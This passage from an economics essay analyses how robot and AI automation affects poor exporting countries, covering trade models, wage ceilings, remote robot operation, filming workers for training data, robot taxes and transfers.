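In this version, the poor country doesn't lose output in the long run, but it falls further behind the rich country if robots substitute closely for workers. The formula gives another reason not to scale up small effects. With σ at 3, a 10 percent improvement in robots raises the rich country's output by 2 percent, a doubling by 39 percent, and a tripling by 205 percent.

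The most dramatic results come from setting σ at the top of its plausible range. Across 43 countries in 2010, wages that were 1 percent higher went with robot density that was about 1.65 percent higher. Alonso and colleagues take this and similar evidence to suggest a σ between 1.5 and 3. Comparing Mexico with the United States suggests a lower figure. If American factory workers earn six times as much as Mexican ones, a σ of 3 implies that American factories have 216 times as many robots per worker, but they have only about five times as many. This is partly because multinationals copy their robot lines abroad, and the model also covers machines other than industrial robots.

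### Savings that leave the poor country

The poor country can lose output during the transition to the long run. Alonso and colleagues assume that robot productivity doubles over four years. Firms in the rich country then want to borrow to buy robots and build factories, which pushes up interest rates. Savers in the poor country lend to those firms instead of investing at home. With σ at 3, the poor country's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for a long time and its output falls. Wages fall in both countries, but further in the poor one, where they also recover later.

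How much output falls depends on the rise in interest rates. Suppose that they rise from 4 to 5 percent. Capital wears out at 5 percent a year in the model, so an investment now has to earn 10 percent instead of 9. In a country with almost no robots, output changes by the factor

(10/9)^(−α/(1 − α)),

a fall of about 5.5 percent. The capital stock shrinks by 15 percent.

In the long run the poor country consumes more than it produces, because it earns interest on the money it lent abroad. If its government had stopped savings from leaving, the country would have avoided most of the slump but lost nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption. But the model treats each country as a single household, so it can't show that one person loses wages while another collects the interest. It also assumes that moving capital costs nothing. A mill owner in Dhaka can't move money already spent on looms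 into a data centre in Ohio, so a real decline would probably be slower, as owners stopped replacing old machines.

### When the loss is permanent

Robots may replace some workers and help others. In a second version of the model, they replace only unskilled workers. Skilled workers make up 30 percent of the workforce in the rich country and 2 percent in the poor one. With σ at 3, the rich country's output grows by 23 percent instead of 39 percent, and unskilled wages can fall permanently in both countries.

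When the model has two goods, it can predict a permanent loss of output in the poor country. That country makes only the good that relies more on unskilled work. Better robots reduce the demand for unskilled workers, so this good becomes cheaper. Robots and factories are made from the other good, so each unit the poor country exports buys fewer machines, and the country invests and produces less. If σ is high, this loss outweighs its small gain from better robots. The result is similar if robots and factories are made from both goods. The journal version (2022) reaches the same conclusion.

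In the model, if the poor country's good becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to machines, and the country uses almost no robots, it eventually makes about 5.5 percent less of the good. The value of its output, measured in machines, falls by 15 percent. The model assumes that the country produces only this one export good, whereas real exporting countries also produce housing, food and services for their own people.

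### The terms-of-trade argument

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, make a more general argument about the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. They assume that new inventions save labour, so that at current wages employers worldwide want fewer workers, especially unskilled ones. Poor countries own little capital and mainly sell labour, either directly or through exported goods such as shirts. The price of what they sell therefore falls relative to what they buy, which can make a whole country poorer even as the world becomes richer. The gains go to owners of capital and skilled workers, who mostly live elsewhere, and there is no world government to tax them and compensate the losers.

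The first premise is the one most open to doubt, because the scale effect may be larger than the displacement effect. Korinek and Stiglitz describe world output as *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α) and an invention as a small rise in α, the share of income that goes to capital. For each unit by which α rises, labour's income changes by

[(1 − α) × ln(*K*/*L*) − 1] × *Y*.

The first term is the gain from cheaper production and the −1 is the loss from displacement. Suppose that an invention raises α from 0.40 to 0.45, and that *K*/*L* is measured in units such that firms adopt the invention only when *K*/*L* is above 1. If *K*/*L* is 3, world output grows by 5.6 percent but labour's income falls by 3.2 percent. If *K*/*L* is 8, labour's income rises by 1.7 percent, because capital is so plentiful that using more of it raises output a great deal.

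Over time, higher profits lead people to build more capital, which raises wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if labour and capital are the only inputs and the return on capital goes back to its old level, workers end up better off than before. Unskilled workers can lose permanently only if the gains go to another scarce input, such as skilled labour or land.

The size of a terms-of-trade loss depends on how much a country exports. Suppose a country produces $400 billion a year and exports $40 billion of garments, proportions close to Bangladesh's. If garment prices fall by 10 percent, the same exports earn $4 billion less, so the country loses purchasing power worth 1 percent of its output. If robots also make its $60 billion of imports 5 percent cheaper, it recovers $3 billion of that loss.

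Robots that only sewed could hardly cut prices by 10 percent. In the earlier example, a $6 shirt contains 33 cents of sewing labour, so even eliminating that cost would make the shirt only 5.5 percent cheaper. A larger fall would also require cheaper cloth or lower profits. The greater danger to a garment exporter is that buyers stop ordering from it.

### The wage ceiling

Where robots can do a whole job, their cost limits what an exporter can pay people to do it. The rule for when sewing returns to the customer's country also gives the highest wage at which it stays abroad:

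*w* ≤ *R* − (*t* × *p* + *f*) / *h*

As before, *R* is the robot's hourly cost, adjusted for its speed. Dividing the tariff, *t* × *p*, and freight, *f*, by the hours of work in a shirt, *h*, converts them to hourly costs. If a rival exporter with robots sells to the same market and pays the same tariff and freight, the factory's ceiling is just *R*. It is also *R* if the factory's owner could install the robots.

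For the $6 shirt in the earlier example, the table gives the highest hourly wage at which the sewing would stay. "None" means the sewing would leave even if people did it for no pay.

| Robot cost per worker-equivalent hour | Robots in the exporter's own factory, or a rival's | Robots in the customer's country, no tariff | 16% tariff | 26% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.84 | $5.84 | $4.94 | $2.06 | $0.26 |
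| $3.50 | $3.50 | $2.60 | None | None |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 | None | None |

A ceiling above today's wage does not cut workers' pay now, but it can stop their pay from rising. With a ceiling of $3.50 an hour, no country could pay its sewing workers the $4 or so that sewing workers in China already cost. Earlier exporters grew out of poverty partly because factory wages could keep rising for decades.

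The cost of using robots also caps migrants' wages, but with no freight to subtract. The strawberry robot described earlier picks for about $1.21 a kilogram before repairs, so a Californian grower would not pay much more than $19 an hour to someone who picks 16 kilograms an hour. That is still far more than most migrants could earn at home.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar ceiling on wages for an economy in which computer systems can do all valuable work, including physical work. A worker's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power and energy needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero because those resources have other uses, and the average wage is higher than before such systems existed. But wages stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo models a single economy, so the higher average wage need not extend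 to poor countries.

Exporting countries can pay much higher wages and still keep the sewing if robots can't do the whole job. If robots do only 14 of the shirt's 20 minutes and American workers do the rest at $20 an hour, as in the earlier example, an average hour of the work costs $10.09 in the United States. With a 26 percent tariff, the highest wage that keeps the sewing abroad then rises from $0.26 to $4.51 an hour.

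Cheaper imports let workers buy more with a given wage, even though they don't raise the ceiling on wages. If a worker spends a fifth of her pay on manufactured goods and robots make them 30 percent cheaper, she can take a 5 percent pay cut and still be slightly better off. Poor families spend much of their income on food, so they gain more if machines also make food cheaper.

### Nearly complete automation

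Latham-Proença's model follows a poor economy that automates in the same way as a rich one, but later. If the cost of machines halves every *h* years and machines are *m* times less favourable relative to labour in the poor country, it lags by

*h* × log₂(*m*)

years. With a three-year halving time and a tenfold disadvantage, the lag is ten years. Growth in the rich economy accelerates from 2 to 18 percent a year as machines take over all tasks. By year 25, the poor country's income is about a fifth of what it would have been if it had automated without delay, though it has still grown much richer than it was.

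The fivefold gap depends on complete automation and a long lag. If machines took over only half of the tasks people now do, the gap would be about 1.8-fold. If the cost of machines halved every year, the lag would shrink to just over three years and the gap to 1.7-fold. The 18 percent growth rate is an assumption from another theoretical model, not an estimate from data. This model also leaves out trade, so the poor country neither loses export orders nor gains from cheaper imports.

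Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the income gap between rich and poor countries might never close. For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest because imported machines and know-how made their underused workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

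An open economy also has to pay for the machines it uses. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a country whose firms replace workers with foreign AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself. When trade balances, the country's total spending is

*E* = (1 − μₜ) × *Y*ₜ / (γₜ + γₙ × μₙ)

where *Y*ₜ is the output of industries that can export, γₜ and γₙ are the shares of spending on their goods and on local services, and μₜ and μₙ are the shares of each sector's revenue that go to foreign suppliers of agents. Suppose that exportable output is $100 billion, γₜ is 0.4 and γₙ is 0.3. Without agents, the country can spend $250 billion. If local services start to pay 20 percent of their revenue abroad, it can spend only $217 billion, unless exportable output grows by 15 percent.

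Using Brazil's accounts, Levy Yeyati calculates that if foreign suppliers keep more than about 15 percent of the cost saving, further use of AI agents in local services reduces the country's output, measured at constant prices and net of what it pays for the agents. This holds however cheap the agents are to run. The loss occurs when wages have already fallen to the lowest level people will accept, so that those who lose work to the agents stop working. For exporters the threshold is about 66 percent, because they can use the agents to sell more abroad, which helps pay for them. The same accounting should apply to leased robots, so a country is more likely to gain when an exporting garment factory rents foreign robots than when a supermarket does.

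*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result because it assumes that displaced workers find other work immediately. They move from formal to informal jobs, and demand for what informal workers sell grows enough to raise its price and protect the real wage. In Levy Yeyati's model, some of these people would be out of work. The outcome in Mexico's export towns fell between the two models, as some women became self-employed and others left the labour force.

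Most recent trade models assume much less automation than general substitution. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), in *Through the looking glass*, move some tasks from workers to AI and vary the extent to which less-prepared economies catch up. In their most optimistic scenario, AI adds 35 percent to trade over 15 years and 13 percent to world output, or about 0.8 percent a year. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, expect growth gaps between rich and low-income countries to persist even if low-income countries prepare better. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, find that countries need to use AI widely to stay competitive in the industries it affects most.

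### Whose work machines do, and who owns them

In Alonso and colleagues' model, the poor country loses permanently only if machines replace unskilled workers. If machines replaced skilled workers instead, the price effect would reverse and the poor country's exports would become more valuable. *What will AI do to global inequality?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models that case. In the model, trade equalises pay for the same kind of work everywhere, and the North is richer than the South only because more of its workers are skilled. As AI does more skilled work, skilled pay falls and unskilled pay rises, so average wages in the two regions converge.

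Incomes still diverge, because the North owns most of the AI. The post assumes that the North, with about a fifth of the world's people, receives 80 percent of the profits, which is 16 times as much per person as in the South. The South would have to own about two-thirds of the AI to keep the income gap from widening. This result holds only if AI companies keep making large profits. If competition pushed their prices down to the cost of running the machines, users everywhere would receive the gains and ownership would matter much less.

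Countries can also earn income from natural resources, which machines need but can't make. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if capital can fully replace labour, all the long-run gains go to the owners of these resources. That would favour a copper exporter over a garment exporter, but perhaps not soon. Trammell puts natural resources' share of world income at about 5 percent, so the poorest countries would receive only that much from them even if they owned them all. Some of a country's resources may also belong to foreigners, who own about half of South Africa's.

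For an exporter of manual labour, much depends on which tasks are automated first. AI is now much better at desk work than at physical work, and robots still struggle to sew a shirt. While that lasts, the forum post is a better guide to wages than the more pessimistic version of Alonso and colleagues' model. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), which Latham-Proença's note accompanies, concedes that the outlook for poorer countries changes a lot if physical work is not automated, because they could specialise in physical goods for export.

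The pessimistic models become more relevant if robots get good at sewing and picking. Even then, output falls permanently only if robots are close substitutes for unskilled workers and the country has little to sell besides what those workers produce. The optimistic models, however, understate how hard it is for workers to change jobs, as the simulation by Artuc and colleagues did.

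## What exporting countries can do

Exporting countries can look for new buyers of manual work, move into other industries, tax robots or their suppliers, and support people who lose their jobs, though they can't stop factories in Ohio or Guangdong from buying robots.

### Operating robots from abroad

About 60 people in a Manila office building look after robots that restock shelves in more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. The robots come from Telexistence, a Tokyo company, and the operators work for the startup Astro Robotics.

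Teleoperation of this kind could replace some of the income that countries lose when machines take migrants' jobs. Japan is short of workers but has been cautious about admitting foreigners, and the robots let Filipinos do physical work there without a visa.

Filipinos who operate robots in Japan remotely earn $250 to $315 a month, about as much as call centre agents, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*. That is roughly $1.45 to $1.80 an hour for a 40-hour week. Telexistence advertised a similar job in Japan from 1,450 yen an hour (about $11 at the time), according to SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted* (2022).

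The robots need help about 4 percent of the time, and each operator manages up to 50 of them. If 50 robots each needed help 4 percent of the time, two would need it at once, on average. So either most operators manage fewer robots, or the 4 percent refers to tasks and helping a robot takes less time than the task.

Looking after robots creates few jobs because one person can handle so many. Sixty people look after the robots in 300 stores, or one person for every five stores. Japan has 56,000 convenience stores, according to NVIDIA, so at that ratio putting robots in all of them would create only about 11,000 jobs in Manila.

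The operators are also helping to train their replacements. Telexistence gives recordings of their work to Physical Intelligence, an American company, and the two companies want to turn the operators' tasks into what Telexistence calls "fully autonomous operations". If robots needed help with 1 percent of tasks instead of 4, it would take four times as many robots to keep the same number of operators busy. A laundry-folding company that uses Physical Intelligence models reports that its remote specialists already step in less often.

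Demand for remote operators may still grow for some years, because robots keep entering new kinds of work. *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (International Business Times, November 2026) described a San Francisco startup, Aktoria Robotics, that offers remote operators to companies whose robots can't yet work without human help.

Driverless taxis use remote helpers too, mostly to advise the car rather than steer it. Hawkins reported in The Verge that Waymo has about 70 on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines. Keeping those 35 posts filled around the clock takes about 150 full-time workers. Seven American companies answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Only Waymo used helpers abroad, and all seven refused to disclose how often people step in. Signals between Waymo's cars and its helpers took 250 milliseconds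 for those overseas and 150 for those in the United States. Markey's office then announced a bill that would set standards for where such helpers may work, and such a law could end the overseas jobs before better software does.

Cheap remote operators could also take work from other exporting countries. In the earlier example of a partly automated American shirt line, workers paid $20 an hour did the six minutes of work that machines couldn't, and moving the sewing to the United States was worthwhile only if the tariff was above 46 percent. Suppose someone in Manila earning $1.60 an hour could do those six minutes through a robot at 60 percent of a worker's speed. An hour of a worker's output would then cost about $8.50, and the break-even tariff would fall to 26 percent, about what the United States already charges on a Bangladeshi T-shirt. Sewing remotely would be much harder than picking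 up a can, but if it worked, the new jobs in Manila would replace jobs in Dhaka.

### Filming manual work

Companies that build robots pay for video of people's hands at work to train the machines. Thousands of Indians now record such video, according to an AFP story in Business Report (2026). A woman in Chennai earned 250 rupees an hour, a little over $2, for using a phone strapped to her head to film herself slicing mangoes. Stallholders in Bengaluru received 300 rupees an hour. Several knew that the robots might eventually do their work, according to Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026).

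These rates are high for manual workers in India. A tailor near Delhi interviewed for The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back* earned 18,500 rupees a month in April 2026, or about 89 rupees an hour for a 48-hour week.

But garment workers who wore cameras for about two weeks at two factories near Delhi received only a mango drink. Egolab, the startup that supplied the cameras, offered factories free reports on how long their workers sat idle. Many workers suspected the real purpose and kept taking the cameras off, and the trials soon stopped. Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* reports that Egolab says its subjects are volunteers, but that workers at one of the factories said nobody had asked for their consent. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarises a Guardian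 investigation, reports that factories were paid for taking part.

Filming for robotics labs won't create enough work to make up for many lost factory jobs. Scroll cites an estimate that the labs will buy between 100 million and 1 billion hours of video over two to three years. Even a billion hours over three years would provide only about 170,000 full-time jobs, while India's textile industry employs nearly 45 million people.

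The pay may not last either, because a company buys a recording once and can copy it without limit. Build AI, the American company that bought Egolab, had already put 100,000 hours of video online for anyone to use. Once labs have enough video of common tasks, they will probably pay only for recordings of rarer skills.

Individual consent does little to protect workers, since a robot that learns from film of one tailor can replace others who refused to be filmed. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, told Scroll that workers need collective rights over such data. A union with those rights could demand a continuing fee, but a lab might then film workers in another country.

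India's IT ministry has opened an investigation into Human Archive, another company that films workers, according to the OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026). But the consent rules in India's data protection law do not take effect until mid-2027.

### How much work can move abroad

Baldwin and Dingel, in *Telemigration and Development*, examine how many jobs poorer countries could gain from remote work. Earlier researchers estimated that employers could move abroad 11 to 38 percent of jobs in rich countries. Baldwin and Dingel point out that far fewer may move, because workers abroad must also have the right skills, speak the language well and often work the same hours. Remote-capable jobs tend to depend more on good English and on persuading others than other jobs do. A graduate in Manila may qualify for them, but a sewing worker with only primary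 schooling probably won't.

Baldwin and Dingel then used a gravity equation, in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. They estimated that trade in business services is about 0.7 percent lower for every 1 percent increase in distance. In their model, exports of these services would rise by 18 percent if distance shrank by a quarter, which would put Bangalore about as near to a company in California as Taipei is now. To convert exports into jobs, they treated the entire value of the exports as wages.

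| Exporter | Assumed hourly wage | Jobs serving the US and EU in 2019 | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $2.34 | 6.29 million | 1.11 million |
| China | $12.45 | 1.26 million | 0.22 million |
| Brazil | $3.96 | 0.93 million | 0.16 million |

India's gain would equal about 0.2 percent of its labour force of roughly 500 million. The 18 percent is an approximation, and the equation itself gives 23 percent, or about 1.4 million jobs for India, which is still very few. Baldwin and Dingel conclude that remote work starts from too small a base to transform poor countries without some radical change.

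That conclusion depends on trade responding in the same proportion however far costs fall. Baldwin and Dingel also describe a model in which a modest further fall in costs could move a large amount of work to poorer countries. Recent growth is a better reason for optimism. India's exports of business services grew by 12 percent a year between 2005 and 2019, before adjusting for inflation. Another 20 years at that rate would make them almost ten times as large, although higher wages would absorb part of the increase. Baldwin and Dingel's calculation also leaves out manual work done through robots, a kind of work that hardly existed in 2019.

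### Growth through services

Most people who lose factory work will need jobs closer to home. Rodrik and Stiglitz (2026), in *A New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations*, argue that exporting manufactured goods is no longer enough to make today's low-income countries rich. They want governments to promote green industry and services that employ many people, but acknowledge that there is no successful model to copy. Rodrik (2026), in *Towards a New Growth Model*, concedes that the maximum growth rate is now lower, but thinks growth can still be healthy and widely shared.

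More jobs in shops, care and transport would give displaced sewing workers alternatives and limit how far their wages fall. These jobs are also hard to replace with robots in another country. But a restaurant in Dhaka can't grow through exports as a shirt factory can, because it depends on local incomes, which fall when garment jobs disappear.

Local services such as hairdressing also bring in no foreign currency. A country that loses $1 billion of garment exports still needs foreign currency to pay for imported fuel and machinery. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) warns of the risk of moving into services too early, before a country has an industrial base to support them.

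Green industry has a similar split. Installing solar panels and insulating houses create local jobs, but they don't earn foreign currency. Making panels and batteries for export does, but China already dominates that business with highly automated factories.

Call centres and back offices earn foreign currency, but they too are exposed to AI. Hiru News points out that such work is repetitive, which makes it easy both to send abroad and to automate. The Brookings Institution estimated that 86 percent of customer service tasks have high potential for automation. If AI took over all of those tasks, the industry would need about seven times as much business to keep all its workers.

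Employment has not collapsed in this way so far. In the Philippines, outsourcing employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, according to *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). Rogelberg describes the jobs as call centre jobs, but the number probably covers the whole outsourcing industry, since the trade association that supplied it is aiming for 2.5 million workers across the industry by 2028.

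Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment company Apollo, attributes the growth to a scale effect: companies handle more calls when calls become cheaper. In a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised output per hour by 14 percent. The industry has been growing by about 8 percent a year, so less than two years of growth would offset the labour saved by a gain of that size. But software that handles a call from start to finish displaces far more labour than software that helps an agent, and the employment figures stop in 2025.

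Slok also points to unemployment, which fell between 2021 and July 2026 from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from around 7 to 6 percent in India. This is weak evidence, because 2021 was a pandemic year and people who lose office jobs in these countries may take informal work rather than become unemployed.

The Philippine outsourcing industry's plan to reach 2.5 million workers requires it to keep growing at nearly its past rate. Outsource Accelerator reports that the industry has committed $25 million a year to retraining, which is only $12.50 per current worker. American politics may affect the industry as much as technology does. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that executives in the Philippines fear a difficult period.

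### Parts and electronics

Exporting countries could instead try to benefit from robots abroad by making parts for automated factories, as Vietnam has done in electronics. In the trade estimates described earlier, robots in rich countries benefited trade in parts more than trade in finished goods.

Moving into electronics is harder for a country that exports mostly clothes. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* cites research showing that countries diversify most successfully into products that need similar know-how. Carmakers' skills carry over to electronics, for example, but sewing teaches a worker little that helps in making circuit boards. Bangladesh would need to attract foreign companies and train technicians at the same time, because neither is much use without the other.

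Basic skills are also scarce. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), only about one in four city dwellers in Asia and the Pacific, and fewer than one in five people in the countryside, can do a simple spreadsheet calculation. UNDP also cites the One Laptop per Child programme, which delivered computers to schools without enough trained teachers or reliable connections, so many went unused. Factories without technicians would have the same problem with robots.

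Many low-income countries also lack reliable electricity, which matters more as machines replace people. Suppose power cuts stop a factory for a tenth of its working hours, and it pays its workers during the cuts. An hour's sewing by hand then costs $1.11 instead of $1, and with the robot from the earlier example it costs about $6.48 instead of $5.84. An electronics plant may also have to throw away whatever was on the line when the power failed.

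Even a successful move may protect export earnings better than jobs. *Globotics and Development* considers an extreme case in which robots do almost all factory work, and compares such factories to oil wells, which produce valuable exports but employ few people. Vietnam is far from that point, but low-skilled workers in districts with many robots have already lost formal jobs. A government that attracts such factories would have to tax them and spend the money on everyone else, but governments often attract foreign companies by promising low taxes.

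### Taxes on robots

A robot tax in a rich country would make it more expensive to move production home, but even a heavy one would help garment exporters only a little. If the United States charged 20 percent on the $44,000 sewing robot in the earlier example, the robot's hourly cost would rise by about 61 cents and the cost of sewing a shirt by 20 cents. The break-even tariff would rise from 22 to 25 percent. Removing the 10 percent tariff that the United States added in July would save an importer 60 cents a shirt, three times as much.

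Makers of parts, such as Morocco's harness factories, might even lose from such a tax, because their customers would grow less.

Taxing robots in the exporting country could slow the loss of jobs in its own factories and pay for retraining. But a Vietnamese factory that pays the tax could lose orders and jobs to factories elsewhere that don't. Bangladesh has hardly any robots to tax. Governments could start by ending tax breaks for imported machinery.

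South Korea's so-called robot tax was a cut in a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites one evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. It also cites critics who think robot taxes are hard to define and administer. The definition matters because a knitting machine isn't an industrial robot, so a tax on robots alone would push factories towards other machines that replace just as many people.

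*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a theoretical case for taxing automation. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every firm that sells to them, but the firm that replaced them bears only a small part of the loss. If there are *N* firms and each automated task costs them ℓ in lost sales altogether, the right tax per task is

ℓ × (1 − 1/*N*).

If automation by one of ten firms reduces their combined sales by $4, that firm loses only 40 cents, so the tax is $3.60, the amount the other nine lose. The argument for the tax is weaker for exporters. A sewing worker in Dhaka does not buy the shirts she makes for Hamburg, so her employer loses no sales when it dismisses her, though local shops do. The argument also gives a rich country no reason to consider sales lost in Dhaka when it sets its own tax.

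Guerreiro and colleagues found that the best robot tax falls to zero over time, as displaced workers retire and younger people choose other occupations. This result depends on young people having other occupations to choose, which is less certain in a country with few alternatives to garment work.

### How robot makers spread the effects

A tax in one country can also affect robot prices in others, because a few multinational companies dominate the market for industrial robots. *Global Robots* (Leone, 2026) models how these companies set prices and choose which countries to enter. Their responses to robot policies amplify the effects and spread them to other countries.

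An exporting country that campaigns for an American robot tax can't be sure that it will gain. If the tax makes the American market less profitable and a robot maker leaves, the remaining makers face less competition and may raise their prices, which would reduce American robot purchases by more than the tax alone. Elsewhere, makers might cut prices in Asia to use their spare capacity, which would help Vietnamese factories but also the Chinese ones that compete with Bangladesh. Or they might spend less on developing new robots because they expect to sell fewer, which would slow automation everywhere.

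If exporting countries use more foreign robots, they may also want to tax the profits that go abroad in rental fees. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a tax on the machines themselves hardly slows the growth of foreign ownership. In the simulation, competition keeps profits on the machines low, and most of the profit comes from the software that runs them. A tax on the licence fees for that software works much better.

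Such levies risk trade retaliation. Around ten European countries tax the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, at 1.5 to 7.5 percent, according to *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026). In February 2025 the US administration ordered its trade representative to consider reopening investigations into six of these taxes. A garment-exporting country would be even more vulnerable. If it paid $200 million a year in robot licence fees and sold $8 billion of clothes to the United States, a 5 percent levy on the fees would raise $10 million, while each extra percentage point of American tariff would cost up to $80 million.

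### Cash support and insurance

When export jobs disappear, governments can replace part of the lost income. The cost depends mainly on how long the support lasts. Suppose a country roughly the size of Bangladesh, with 4 million garment workers and a yearly output of $400 billion, loses a tenth of those jobs. Paying each worker $68 a month, half the new Bangladeshi minimum wage, for six months would cost about $163 million, or 0.04 percent of output. If all 4 million lost their jobs and needed support permanently, it would cost $3.3 billion a year, about a tenth of tax revenue in a country that collects 8 percent of its output in tax.

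Korinek and Stiglitz also see limited scope for redistribution in developing countries. They suggest spending on infrastructure and education, which employs many people and provides roads or skills that help the country grow. Building roads wouldn't suit every dismissed sewing worker, though, and a government would have to make sure women got some of the jobs.

Health insurance that doesn't depend on a job may be a good first step, because it protects families' access to doctors when work disappears. Evidence on infant deaths in Mexico's export towns gives some support for this, though it doesn't prove that insurance would have prevented the deaths.

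In 2026 Bangladesh raised the minimum wage for garment workers, and a state government in the Delhi region announced a 35 percent rise in its minimum wage after strikes. Both governments were responding to protests over pay, not to robots. Higher minimum wages help people who still have jobs in registered factories, but not those whose factories have closed.

### Visas and international transfers

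Agreements that let people work abroad can bring in far more money than teleoperation does. The 60 robot operators in Manila earn about $200,000 a year in total. Just 20 migrant farm workers would match that if each sent home $10,000, as in the earlier example. Even a temporary agreement can have lasting benefits, as in Malawi, where work in foreign mines improved schooling.

The jobs most open to migrants are often ones that companies are trying to automate, so a labour migration agreement that covers only fruit picking could lose its value once robots can pick fruit. Agreements that also cover care and construction would spread the risk.

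The main obstacle is that voters in rich countries often oppose immigration, which also weakens Pritchett's case for admitting workers instead of inventing machines to replace them. A country with a labour shortage may still prefer to invest in machines rather than open its borders. Japan's government, for example, is putting $6.3 billion into robotics, according to a report that Fortune (2026) cites.

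International transfers could compensate countries whose exports lose value because of automation. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that taxing the winners need not do much damage, because many of them gain without having contributed to the inventions. But no institution has the power to move the money from, say, California to Cambodia, and governments care mostly about their own citizens.

Korinek and Stiglitz propose changes to international rules. A global tax regime would let countries tax digital transactions within their borders, and a minimum tax on capital might encourage inventions that use more labour. They also want competition and patent rules that suit poorer countries better. Such rules may be easier to agree on than direct payments because they let countries collect their own revenue. But they need the support of the rich countries whose companies would pay, and the American reaction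 to Europe's digital taxes suggests that this support would be hard to get.

Whoever ran a compensation fund would also have to decide how much of each country's loss was due to robots. Mexico is the most closely studied case, and researchers still disagree on whether robots in the United States eliminated about 270,000 Mexican jobs or none. The countries paying into the fund would have an incentive to favour the lower estimate.
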